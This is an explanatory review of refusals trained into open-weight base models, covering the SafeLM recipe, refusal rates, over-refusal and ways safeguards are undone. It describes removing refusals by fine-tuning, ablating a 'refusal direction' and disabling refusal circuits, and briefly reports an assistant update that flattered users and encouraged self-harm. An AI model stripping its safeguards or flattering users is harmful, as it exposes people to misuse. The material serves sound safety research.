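# Refusals built into open base models: resistance to misuse, over-refusal, and the needs of developers and researchers

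## What a base model is, and why its refusals are disputed

A base model is a large language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and content filters on top of base models, and several developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Engineers commonly assumed that a base model would continue any text it received, harmful or not, and would learn to decline harmful requests only in later training. Some developers now include examples of such refusals in the data for the first phase of training, so that the base model already declines. This may hinder misuse, but it also means that the original developer chooses which requests the model should refuse, and many people who build on the model would rather make that choice themselves.

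### From continuing text to answering requests

Pretraining is the long first phase of training. The developer feeds the model the opening of a document and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), to make the text that actually came next more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations as typical documents. Good prediction takes more than grammar. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, the model needs some procedure for multiplication. To finish a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants.

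This procedure does not favour answering a question over any other plausible continuation. Given a question, a base model may answer it or produce five more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. A developer can still get a rough assistant out of it by laying out the input as a dialogue, with the user's request followed by an empty assistant turn for the model to fill. Marks and colleagues mention an early version in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations before the request, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

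If a base model's training data contain many dialogues in which an assistant turns down a request for malware, a polite refusal is the probable next line when a similar request comes up. A pretrained refusal is a tendency of this kind, learned before assistant training begins, whether or not the developer intended it.

Post-training is the later phase that produces the actual assistant. The developer again uses dialogues, but now adjusts the weights to match the assistant's turns to the developer's preferences, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Safety training in the usual sense happens in this phase. Many developers add mid-training between pretraining and post-training, which is a final period of text prediction on selected data.

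Most of a model's training comes before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or a piece of one), 100 billion tokens of mid-training, a shorter stage that accustoms the model to long documents, and then post-training. For the larger model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The team included instruction data, meaning requests paired with good responses, in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training. Most models released as "base" have been trained on some instruction data, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which announces a model family that includes one checkpoint without any. A base model today is therefore seldom just a predictor of web pages, even when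 nobody set out to make it refuse.

### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private offers the model through its own servers, where it can block requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a faulty version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot roll back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work.

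A developer can attach a usage policy to a download but cannot enforce it centrally. Any filter that comes with the model runs on the user's machine, and the user can switch it off, so a rule that is meant to stay with the model has to be built into the weights. Safety training is the only safeguard that still applies once the weights are released, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

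But other people change the weights. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. In benign fine-tuning, the examples are harmless, such as school mathematics, and nobody intends to alter the model's safety behaviour, but it can still deteriorate. Adversarial fine-tuning aims to make the model comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

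A congressional investigation illustrates how much some companies now rely on such models. On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (The Record, 2026), the chairmen used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples, and attributed the trend to low cost, easy customisation and good performance. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model, embedded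 in a larger system, could take six months.

The chairmen worry about dependence on China and want such models kept out of federal contract work, but two of their points apply to open weights from any country. In the report posted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they point out that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, each of which carries the original training and behaviour. They also say that stripping the safeguards from one highly capable open model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Inherited behaviour can therefore persist unnoticed in the products of firms that never chose it, while someone determined to remove it can do so cheaply.

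### Who builds on base models

Operators are the companies and people who adapt a model and offer it to users under their own content policy. These policies differ for good reasons, since a publisher of crime fiction needs violent scenes that a homework tutor for ten-year-olds does not. Operators who rely on a model's existing safety behaviour adopt principles that someone else wrote, often vaguely, and that they cannot control. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes this problem from the standpoint of organisations deploying AI. These operators may also inherit refusals of ordinary questions that their customers have good reason to ask.

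A second line of work produces guard classifiers, separate models that label requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. These also have a built-in policy. Llama Guard 4, for example, classifies text using the list of harms on which Meta trained it, though a platform can supply different categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this with the rules of the social network Bluesky. Training a classifier requires many examples of what it should catch. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 labelled texts for its classifier. When real examples are scarce or private, builders who want to generate them need a model that will not refuse to write them.

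Safety researchers and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do, study refusals but also have to get past them, because a refusal can hide the very ability they are trying to measure. They therefore often work with a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning, since developers can learn little about this from its behaviour at release. Testers also value open weights because they can attack the model with the same public tools that an adversary would use.

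### Refusing, not knowing, and being watched

Suppose someone asks four models how to make a dangerous virus more transmissible, and none gives a usable answer. The reasons may be very different, and some may take much more effort to undo than others.

When a model has the relevant knowledge but declines to share it, the knowledge is still in its weights, and a cleverly worded prompt or further training may bring it out. Several researchers describe ordinary safety fine-tuning as a behavioural "wrapper" that leaves the underlying abilities in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, discusses this view.

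A model can also be trained without documents on a dangerous subject, such as virology. This is called knowledge filtering, and it leaves the model without knowledge that a prompt could draw out. The same review describes filtered models of 6.9 billion parameters that withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, Casper and colleagues note that such a model can still answer questions on the subject if the user pastes in a textbook or scientific paper that contains the answer.

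The third model's developer removed toxic text, such as abuse and pornography, but kept the scientific text. That model is less likely to produce insults, but it has no particular tendency to refuse a politely phrased question about viruses. If it fails to answer, it may simply be a weak model. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can give durable protection, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. Findings about the durability of filtering out virology therefore don't show that a model is durably protected because it was trained on many refusals or on little toxic text.

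In the fourth case, the model answered, but a guard classifier blocked the reply before it reached the user. This can be a strong defence on a company's own server, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts controls by whether a developer applies them to the training data, the learning process, or the system around the finished model. Pretrained refusals are easy to misclassify in this scheme because the developer works on the data, as with knowledge filtering, but the result is a behaviour rather than a gap in knowledge. Experiments are needed to determine how robust that behaviour is.

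### Two numbers

Experimenters mainly report two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, some of which only sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the model complies with 30 of the harmful requests and refuses 24 of the harmless ones, its ASR is 15% and its over-refusal rate is 12%. After more training on refusals, it might comply with only 10 harmful requests but refuse 60 harmless ones, which would lower the ASR to 5% and raise the over-refusal rate to 30%. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of 0% but be useless, so an ASR means little without the over-refusal rate.

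The first measure is harder to apply to base models. Ordinary safety tests assume a chat assistant, but a base model may be given only a fragment of text to continue, so Maini and colleagues had to build separate tests for that case. A garbled continuation is neither compliance nor refusal, so the score also depends on how the tester counts it.

### The case for early refusals and the case for raw material

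The disagreement is largely about whether a refusal learned early in training takes an attacker much more effort to remove than one learned late, and whether the difference justifies the problems it causes for everyone else.

Those who want safety built into the model from the start argue that safety training added at the end is too easily removed to be relied on. Fewer than 100 training examples have been enough to reverse techniques meant to harden open-weight models, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A firm can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes on ordinary data, and release an unsafe product without noticing. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) attributes this fragility to standard safety training, which teaches a model to answer many kinds of harmful prompts with a few stock phrases. The model learns this pattern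 quickly, and later training overwrites it just as quickly. Mixing safety examples into the later training does not reliably prevent this. The proposed remedy is to teach refusal throughout pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes training on requests paired with refusals that include a brief reason and sometimes a safer alternative, so that declining becomes part of how the model models conversation in general. Studies that *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) draws on found that safety-pretrained models keep their safety substantially better under later fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% with SafeLM, their openly released models, although they combined refusals with several other measures. On this view, a developer who cannot recall a released model owes the public the most durable safeguard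 available, which protects the people who never change the safety settings, probably the majority.

The opposing view is that a base model is raw material, and that whoever builds a product from it should decide what the product may say. The operator can foresee which laws, languages, professions and audiences a downloaded model will meet, while its developer cannot. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) objects on these grounds to the one-size-fits-all approach, under which a model declines whatever its provider deems unsafe, because users' needs differ and retraining a model for each of them is expensive. A refusal in the pretraining data makes the mismatch worse, because the operator did not choose it, may not know of it and, if the first camp is right about durability, will struggle to remove it. Researchers also lose a model that reflects little besides its training text. Arcee AI released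 *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* "without any pre-baked alignment" so that researchers could study such a model. Refusals burden determined attackers least. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, early refusals mostly burden honest users, and rules are better placed in the operator's own post-training, in a guard classifier the operator can configure, and, for the gravest hazards, in knowledge filtering.

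## How refusals get into a base model

Base models already refused some harmful requests before the SafeLM project set out to teach them to. In 2024, researchers sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to something in the harmful ones.

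The researchers formatted each request as a dialogue with an empty assistant turn. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so the count misses refusals worded differently. They advised against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. Even so, 48% is far from the indiscriminate compliance that engineers had commonly assumed.

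### Why a text predictor refuses

In these tests, the base model continues a conversation in which someone asks an assistant for something harmful. Assistants often turn down such requests, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction. A refusal would be a worse prediction if the prompt introduced the second speaker as a gangster's henchman.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "alignment prior" to mean the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character. The model's refusal rate partly measures what it has learned about how that character behaves.

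One of the 2024 researchers showed how much the prompt matters in a follow-up on Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public text collection dating from 2020. Given the same harmful requests and with its weights unchanged, Pythia refused 13% when the prompt merely labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of the replies were what the researchers called incompetent refusals, in which the model declines on the grounds that it doesn't understand the request or doesn't know how to help.

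The first words of the reply also matter. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording. They labelled the speakers as user and assistant, sampled eight replies to each request, and graded them with a guard classifier. The model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. About 27% of its replies to unsafe requests were harmful, so roughly one in six were neither refusals nor harmful.

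The researchers then started every reply with "I'm sorry" and let the model write the rest. It now refused 99.4% of the unsafe requests, but also 89.1% of the safe ones. A refusal is by far the most likely way for a reply to continue after an apology, whatever the user asked. The model therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless requests mostly when it generates its first words. In a separate search for likely openings, this apology ranked sixth on unsafe requests and did not appear in the list for ordinary ones.

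### Refusal rates in newer base models

Many base models refused requests in 2026 measurements, but their refusal rates varied widely. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used BeaverTails, a collection of harmful queries. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports replies to 200 direct requests from another test, GuidedBench.

| Base model | Test | Harmful requests refused | Source |
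|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GuidedBench | 97.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Olmo 3 7B | XSTest | 56.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | BeaverTails | 48.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaMA | GuidedBench | 47.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 35.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Ministral | GuidedBench | 29.5% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
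| Mistral 7B | BeaverTails | 15.6% | Yu and colleagues |

The two Qwen figures differ by more than sixty percentage points. The tests used different requests, and may also have used different model versions, prompt layouts and rules for counting a refusal, so the table cannot be used to rank developers. The OLMo family shows a similar spread. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found little refusal in an OLMo base checkpoint on 60 prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, whereas all four later checkpoints refused nearly every one. An operator who wants to know how a particular base model behaves has to test it with the prompt layout the product will use.

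### Four possible causes

An early explanation was that chatbot transcripts had leaked into the training data, but they can't be the only cause. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its replies online, including refusals, so a model trained on later web pages will have been trained on some of them. However, the web text used to train LLaMA 1 predates ChatGPT, and that model still refused about half of the harmful requests in the 2024 experiment. Pythia's training text is older still.

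They may explain the style of the refusals. Those from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 often read like a chat assistant's. LLaMA 1's were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones from Vicuna, a chat model built on it. The researchers acknowledged that LLaMA 1 is also a less capable model, which sometimes just repeated the instruction, and that its refusals might be cruder for that reason.

Ordinary human refusals are a second possible source. People often write online that they are sorry but can't help, usually because they don't know the answer. This would explain why so many of the older models' refusals were claims of incompetence rather than objections to the request. A cleaner test would use a model whose training data cannot contain any chatbot output. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* provides a base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and a modern counterpart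 with the same architecture and amount of training compute. If the pre-1931 model declined harmful requests, it could only have learned to do so from human writing.

A third possibility is that developers put refusals into the base model, perhaps unintentionally, by adding instruction data before post-training. Qwen 2's developers report adding such data and using earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining text. They have said less about Qwen 1.5, the version in the 2024 experiment. Olmo 3 is better documented. According to Ettinger and colleagues, conversations originally compiled for training assistants make up 1.1% of its mid-training mix, and older instruction data makes up 5%. More than 6% consists of reasoning traces, step-by-step deliberations written by other AI models, including Google's Gemini.

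Wang and colleagues found a hint that these traces affect refusals. When they started Olmo's replies with an opening typical of reasoning traces, the model refused 81.9% of unsafe requests and only 4.2% of safe ones. One refusal began with a statement that the user was asking about something serious and illegal. The same opening didn't help in two Qwen 3 base models, so the effect seems to depend on a model's training data.

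The fourth candidate is filtering. Gemma 2's developers removed some unsafe text from its pretraining data. Removing examples of people complying with harmful requests might make refusals relatively more likely, even if nobody added any. But filtering does not reliably have this effect. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the pages they had rated safest, it became somewhat easier to attack, although they measured this after further training.

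The training data provides more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues searched Olmo's pretraining and mid-training sources and collected 1,800 documents with paragraphs that begin with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". They compared the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) on these documents with its activity while replying. When a reply opened with an apology, the model's activity moved closer to its activity on the refusal documents. This correlation doesn't prove that the documents caused the refusals.

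The same researchers did establish cause and effect for a different behaviour. Many of the reasoning traces begin with "Okay", and starting a reply with that word after a paragraph break makes Olmo reason at length. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mid-training mix and trained the model again. When replies started with "Chicken", the retrained model got 37.2% of answers right on a mathematics test, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the unedited data. A comparable experiment on refusals would be to delete the refusal documents, retrain the model and count the remaining refusals.

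The evidence shows that leaked transcripts cannot fully explain the refusals, but it does not establish how much each of the other three causes contributes. Leaving out web pages from after 2022 would therefore not be enough for a developer who wants a base model without refusals. Leaving out instruction data, as Arcee AI did for its TrueBase checkpoint, removes one more source, but the text would still contain human refusals.

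### Does post-training build on the same mechanism?

If base models already refuse, post-training might strengthen the existing mechanism or build a separate one. The 2024 researchers investigated this with a method others had developed for chat models. They recorded a model's internal activity on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They treated the resulting list of numbers, **r**, as a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states and called it the refusal direction.

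To remove this direction from an internal state **x**, they computed

**x′** = **x** − (**x** · **r̂**) **r̂**

where **r̂** is **r** scaled to length one. The product **x** · **r̂** measures how far the state points along the refusal direction. Subtracting that component leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers could also add a multiple of **r** to see whether the model would refuse more.

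In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing a refusal direction taken from the chat model nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. Adding a refusal direction pushed refusals of harmful requests above 88% and made the models refuse harmless ones too. The researchers concluded that in these two families, chat training had reinforced a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. In LLaMA 1, adding a direction also induced refusals, but removing it hardly reduced the ones that the base model produced on its own. The induced refusals were often incompetent when the direction came from the base model.

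Later work has qualified the conclusion about sharing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer, using the base model's direction to steer the post-trained model, and had limited success, even with Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Both findings can be true, because a chat model's direction may include whatever the base model responds to, while the base model's direction lacks something the chat model has come to rely on.

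Olmo 3 is a more striking exception. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the refusal directions of Olmo 3's base and assistant versions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was 0.155, about twice the level that a statistical control allowed for by chance but far from a match. The two directions did not converge late in pretraining either. Across 13 checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into its final form while its cosine with the assistant's stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Olmo 3's base model still refused more than half of the unsafe requests on XSTest, so a base model can evidently refuse often without having much of the mechanism that its assistant version will later use.

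Yu and colleagues searched three base models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, for "refusal circuits", small sets of neurons that produce refusals. The search rewarded a set if it could generate refusals by itself and if the rest of the model complied without it. In each model they found a set containing less than 1% of the parameters that, on its own, refused every BeaverTails query. With that set switched off, the rest of the model refused none. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced the model's safety much less.

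This is good evidence that refusal in these base models depends on identifiable components. It does not show that each model has a single refusal mechanism, because the search could pick any neurons that worked. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on one checkpoint of Llama 3 during safety training, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by only 26%. When they instead started each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit, the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% at first to 78% after 20 checkpoints. Safety training in this case seems to have begun with existing components and gradually reorganised them.

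An operator's post-training may therefore strengthen a base model's existing refusals or add new ones beside them, and which of these happens has to be checked for each model.

### Refusals by design: the SafeLM recipe

Maini and colleagues deliberately put refusals into a base model's training data, which the developers of earlier models may have done by accident. They rated web pages for harm and used other language models to turn the objectionable ones into training text that explains or refuses. Suppose, for example, that a blog post called "Easy money on your street" advises readers to leave fake parking fines on their neighbours' cars and keep the payments.

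The first step is to score each page from 0 to 5, where 0 means suitable for everyone, including children. Mild swearing scores 1, and casual medical or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2. Non-graphic sexual content or moderate violence scores 3. Strong profanity, conspiracy theories and detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and hate speech, threats and instructions for illegal acts score 5. A page gets the highest score that any part of it receives, so one bad paragraph can determine how a long article is treated. The parking post would probably score 4.

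Two models rate each page: Qwen 2.5 7B, which follows the written rubric, and a much smaller classifier that the team trained on labelled examples. The team used the higher of the two scores because it cared more about catching harmful text than about avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reference labels. On held-out pages, the pair caught 95% of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored at least 1 and 75% of those it had scored at least 3, but also raised a considerable number of false alarms. Other candidates were worse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

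If the parking post had been milder, such as a rant about traffic wardens with a few insults, it might have scored between 1 and 3. Llama 3.1 8B would then have rewritten it for schoolchildren. The instructions tell the model to keep the ideas, explain why anything sensitive is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. They also set a format at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and a child. In one real example, the model turned a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a child's questions about the picture and a parent's answers about racism. Early versions of the instructions produced text so sanitised that it lost important details, and the team revised them repeatedly. The finished collection, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

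With a score of 4, however, the parking post goes into RefuseWeb, a collection of refusals. A language model turns the page into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines. Here, the first speaker might ask for the wording of an official-looking fine. The reply has to follow five rules:

1. Acknowledge the request without judging the person.
2. State clearly that the speaker can't fulfil it.
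3. Explain briefly what is wrong with it.
4. Suggest a constructive alternative, if there is a suitable one.
5. Stay respectful throughout.

A reply to the parking request could acknowledge that the person needs money, decline to write the notice, point out that it would trick neighbours into paying what they don't owe, and offer to help advertise a car-washing service instead.

The dialogues originally labeled their speakers User and Assistant, but the team systematically replaced these labels with personal names or roles, so in the training data a teacher might refuse a student, or Priya might refuse Tom. The stated purpose was variety and realism, but the swap may also affect when the model refuses. Pythia's refusals depended heavily on whether the prompt described a polite assistant, whereas a model trained on refusals from many kinds of people may be less likely to confine them to one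 character. That would help against someone who rewords the prompt to avoid the assistant role, but it would hinder a novelist whose characters are supposed to agree to terrible things. Maini and colleagues did not test the name swap separately, so its contribution is unknown.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrites the parking dialogue as an article that could appear on an educational website, perhaps headed "Why fake fines are fraud". The article has no user, assistant or refusal, and it presents the reason for the dialogue's refusal as general knowledge about the world. This is the moral-education part of the data.

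Finally, the team inserts a special marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in passages that the scoring identified as unsafe. The markers amount to 5% of the passage's length, and safe text never contains them. The model learns to predict the marker along with the words around it, and so learns to recognise where harmful text is likely.

The marker can also guide the model's output through a procedure called Safe Beam Search, which tracks several possible continuations of a reply at once. At each step, it checks how likely the model is to produce the marker next in each continuation, discards the half where the marker is most likely, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Like any filter outside the weights, this safeguard works only if the person running the model uses it.

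The full recipe makes the base model comply with harmful requests much less often, but it also builds a content policy into the model early. The rubric treats strong profanity as seriously as encouragement to violence, and the harmful requests in RefuseWeb include requests for sexual or adult content. A publisher of adult fiction would be using a model that learned to refuse from pages the publisher's editors might have accepted.

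Other developers have since tried variations. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular safety reflections to the pretraining text and reports a safer base model before any fine-tuning. A later base model may also acquire SafeLM's deliberate refusals by accident, simply because its developer added a public dataset that contains them. Maini and colleagues have published SafeWeb, RefuseWeb and the moral-education articles for anyone to download, and developers do reuse outside data. The Olmo team, for example, adapted several external collections of reasoning traces for its mid-training mix.

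## What pretrained refusals do against harmful use

SafeLM complies with harmful requests less often than a similar model trained on ordinary web text. The difference is large if the person running the model uses its developers' special decoding method, and moderate otherwise. Refusals explain only part of the difference, since Maini and colleagues always tested them together with rewritten web pages.

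### Tests at three stages

SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The comparison model has the same architecture but was trained on raw data: educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The team tested both models after pretraining, after assistant training, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

For the base models, the team rewrote existing harmful requests as openings for the model to continue. For instance, "Tell me how to forge a prescription" might become "To forge a prescription, start by". At this stage, the ASR is the share of openings that the model continues in a harmful way.

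The assistant training combined a large set of general conversations with two public collections of safety examples, and about a tenth of the data consisted of refusals. The comparison model received the same safety training, so any remaining advantage for SafeLM would have to come from pretraining. The team sent both models harmful requests from four public test sets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. It then fine-tuned both models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and repeated the tests.

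| Stage | ASR, standard pretraining | ASR, SafeLM | ASR, SafeLM with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues report that safety pretraining cut the base model's attack success rate (ASR) from 44% to 11%, but this includes the effect of Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam), a decoding method that uses the unsafe-content marker to steer the output. With ordinary decoding, ASR fell by about a third. The drop from 38.8% to 8.4% reported in their abstract also depends on SafeBeam.

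### Why harmless fine-tuning matters most

After safety instruction tuning, the two models were almost equally safe. If everyone used the assistants exactly as released, the pretraining data would make little difference to how they handle direct requests. *Beyond Safe Data* similarly reports that an ordinary model, the researchers' own safety-pretrained model and SafeLM all had near-zero attack success rates on direct requests after post-training.

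But people customise open-weight models. Suppose a tutoring company downloads the standard assistant and fine-tunes it on worked mathematics problems. Nobody at the company wants the tutor to explain how to forge a prescription, and none of the training examples involve forgery. In the experiment, this kind of training raised the standard model's ASR, the share of harmful requests it complies with, from 1.6% to 38.8%.

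SafeLM would comply with about 230 of those requests, or 83 with SafeBeam. This is the main evidence for early safety training, because it concerns people who are content to keep the refusals but weaken them by accident. Maini and colleagues compare the problem to an onion. Post-training changes the outer layers, which later training can peel away, but what the model learned early in pretraining remains at the core.

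The figures support a more limited claim than the team makes. Fine-tuning on mathematics returned each model most of the way to its base model's attack success rate. The standard model reached 38.8%, against 44.1% for its base model, and SafeLM reached 23.0%, against 28.8%. The comparison is rough because the base models continued opening text while the assistants answered requests, but it suggests that safety pretraining did little to stop mathematics training from undoing the later safety training. Its main benefit was that the model fell back to a safer starting point.

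The team calls the increase in SafeLM's attack success rate after benign fine-tuning marginal. That is arguably defensible for the rise from 0.0% to 8.3% with SafeBeam, but not for the rise from 0.7% to 23.0% without it. An operator who fine-tunes SafeLM would still have to test its safety afterwards and probably repeat some safety training.

The model in *Beyond Safe Data* had a similar weakness. Researchers at Tsinghua University inserted a short verdict after every passage of pretraining text, stating whether the passage was safe. They trained the model to stop writing after an unsafe verdict, and included verdicts in its post-training data as well. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model had an ASR of 20.75%. The ASR was zero when the researchers mixed a few of the original post-training examples into the mathematics data and prompted the model to begin its replies with a verdict. A company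 that hosts the model can take both precautions, but it cannot make people who download the weights do so.

### What each ingredient adds

Maini and colleagues tested which parts of the SafeLM recipe mattered by adding them one after another and measuring the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Pretraining data | ASR | Change from previous row, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
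| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Plus marker, with SafeBeam | 8.3% | −14.7 |

The paper reports inconsistent results for moral education. Its text gives an ASR of 20.0%, while two of its charts and the table give 23.0%. The team also says that moral education brought the largest gain, but even at 20.0% the gain would be 5.1 points, less than the gain from refusals.

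The team's explanation for the rise with only the safest pages is that a model not exposed to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possible explanation is that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts.

*Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this second possibility with made-up drugs and health outcomes. The researchers considered it legitimate to ask what a drug does, even if the effect is dangerous, but harmful to ask which drug would cause a dangerous effect. They removed statements such as "heart failure can be caused by drug B" from the training data and kept statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure".

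A small model trained on this data could still reverse the facts. After safety training, it answered 30.6% of the harmful questions when the attacker supplied the start of the reply, and 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did not lower these rates, which were 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The real world is much messier than this, but a pharmacist's assistant likewise has to know which drugs cause heart failure. A developer can't remove every fact that someone could misuse, so there is a case for training the model's behaviour as well.

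In the SafeLM experiment, adding refusals lowered the ASR from 33.6% to 25.1%, a relative drop of about a quarter. This is the most direct estimate of the refusals' effect, but Maini and colleagues never tested adding refusals to the raw data alone or removing them from the full recipe. The refusals may have worked only because the rewritten pages had already taught the model which subjects are sensitive. They might equally have had a larger effect without the rewritten pages, which could have taught some of the same lessons. The moral-education articles derive from the refusal dialogues, so if the articles had been added first, some of the drop credited to the dialogues might have been credited to the articles.

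Testing every combination of rewritten pages, refusals and moral education would take eight pretraining runs. A run of this size took six or seven days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, so the team understandably didn't try them all. With only one reported result for each mixture, a small difference such as the 2.1 points for moral education could be due to chance.

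The attack success rate fell by 30.5 points from the raw data to the full recipe. The largest single reduction came in the last step, with SafeBeam. Nearly half of the total drop came with the marker and SafeBeam, and less than a third with the refusals.

### How SafeBeam works

At each step, SafeBeam drops the half of the candidate continuations with the highest risk of the marker, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Suppose that someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house, and that SafeBeam is tracking two partial replies, or beams. The model might produce these four candidates (the numbers are made up):

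| Candidate | Probability as text | Probability of marker next |
|---|---|---|
| "First, insert a" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| "You will need" | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| "I can't help" | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "A locksmith could" | 0.08 | 0.03 |

An ordinary beam search would keep the two most probable candidates, both of which lead to burglary instructions. SafeBeam discards these and continues with the refusal and the locksmith. It can do this without classifying the request itself as harmful, if the model has learned which continuations tend to come with the marker.

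SafeBeam judges candidates relative to one another and always discards half of them, even when someone has asked for a soup recipe and all of them are harmless. If all the candidates are harmful, it still keeps half. It therefore works best when the model already assigns a fairly high probability to a safe reply, and training on refusals may raise that probability.

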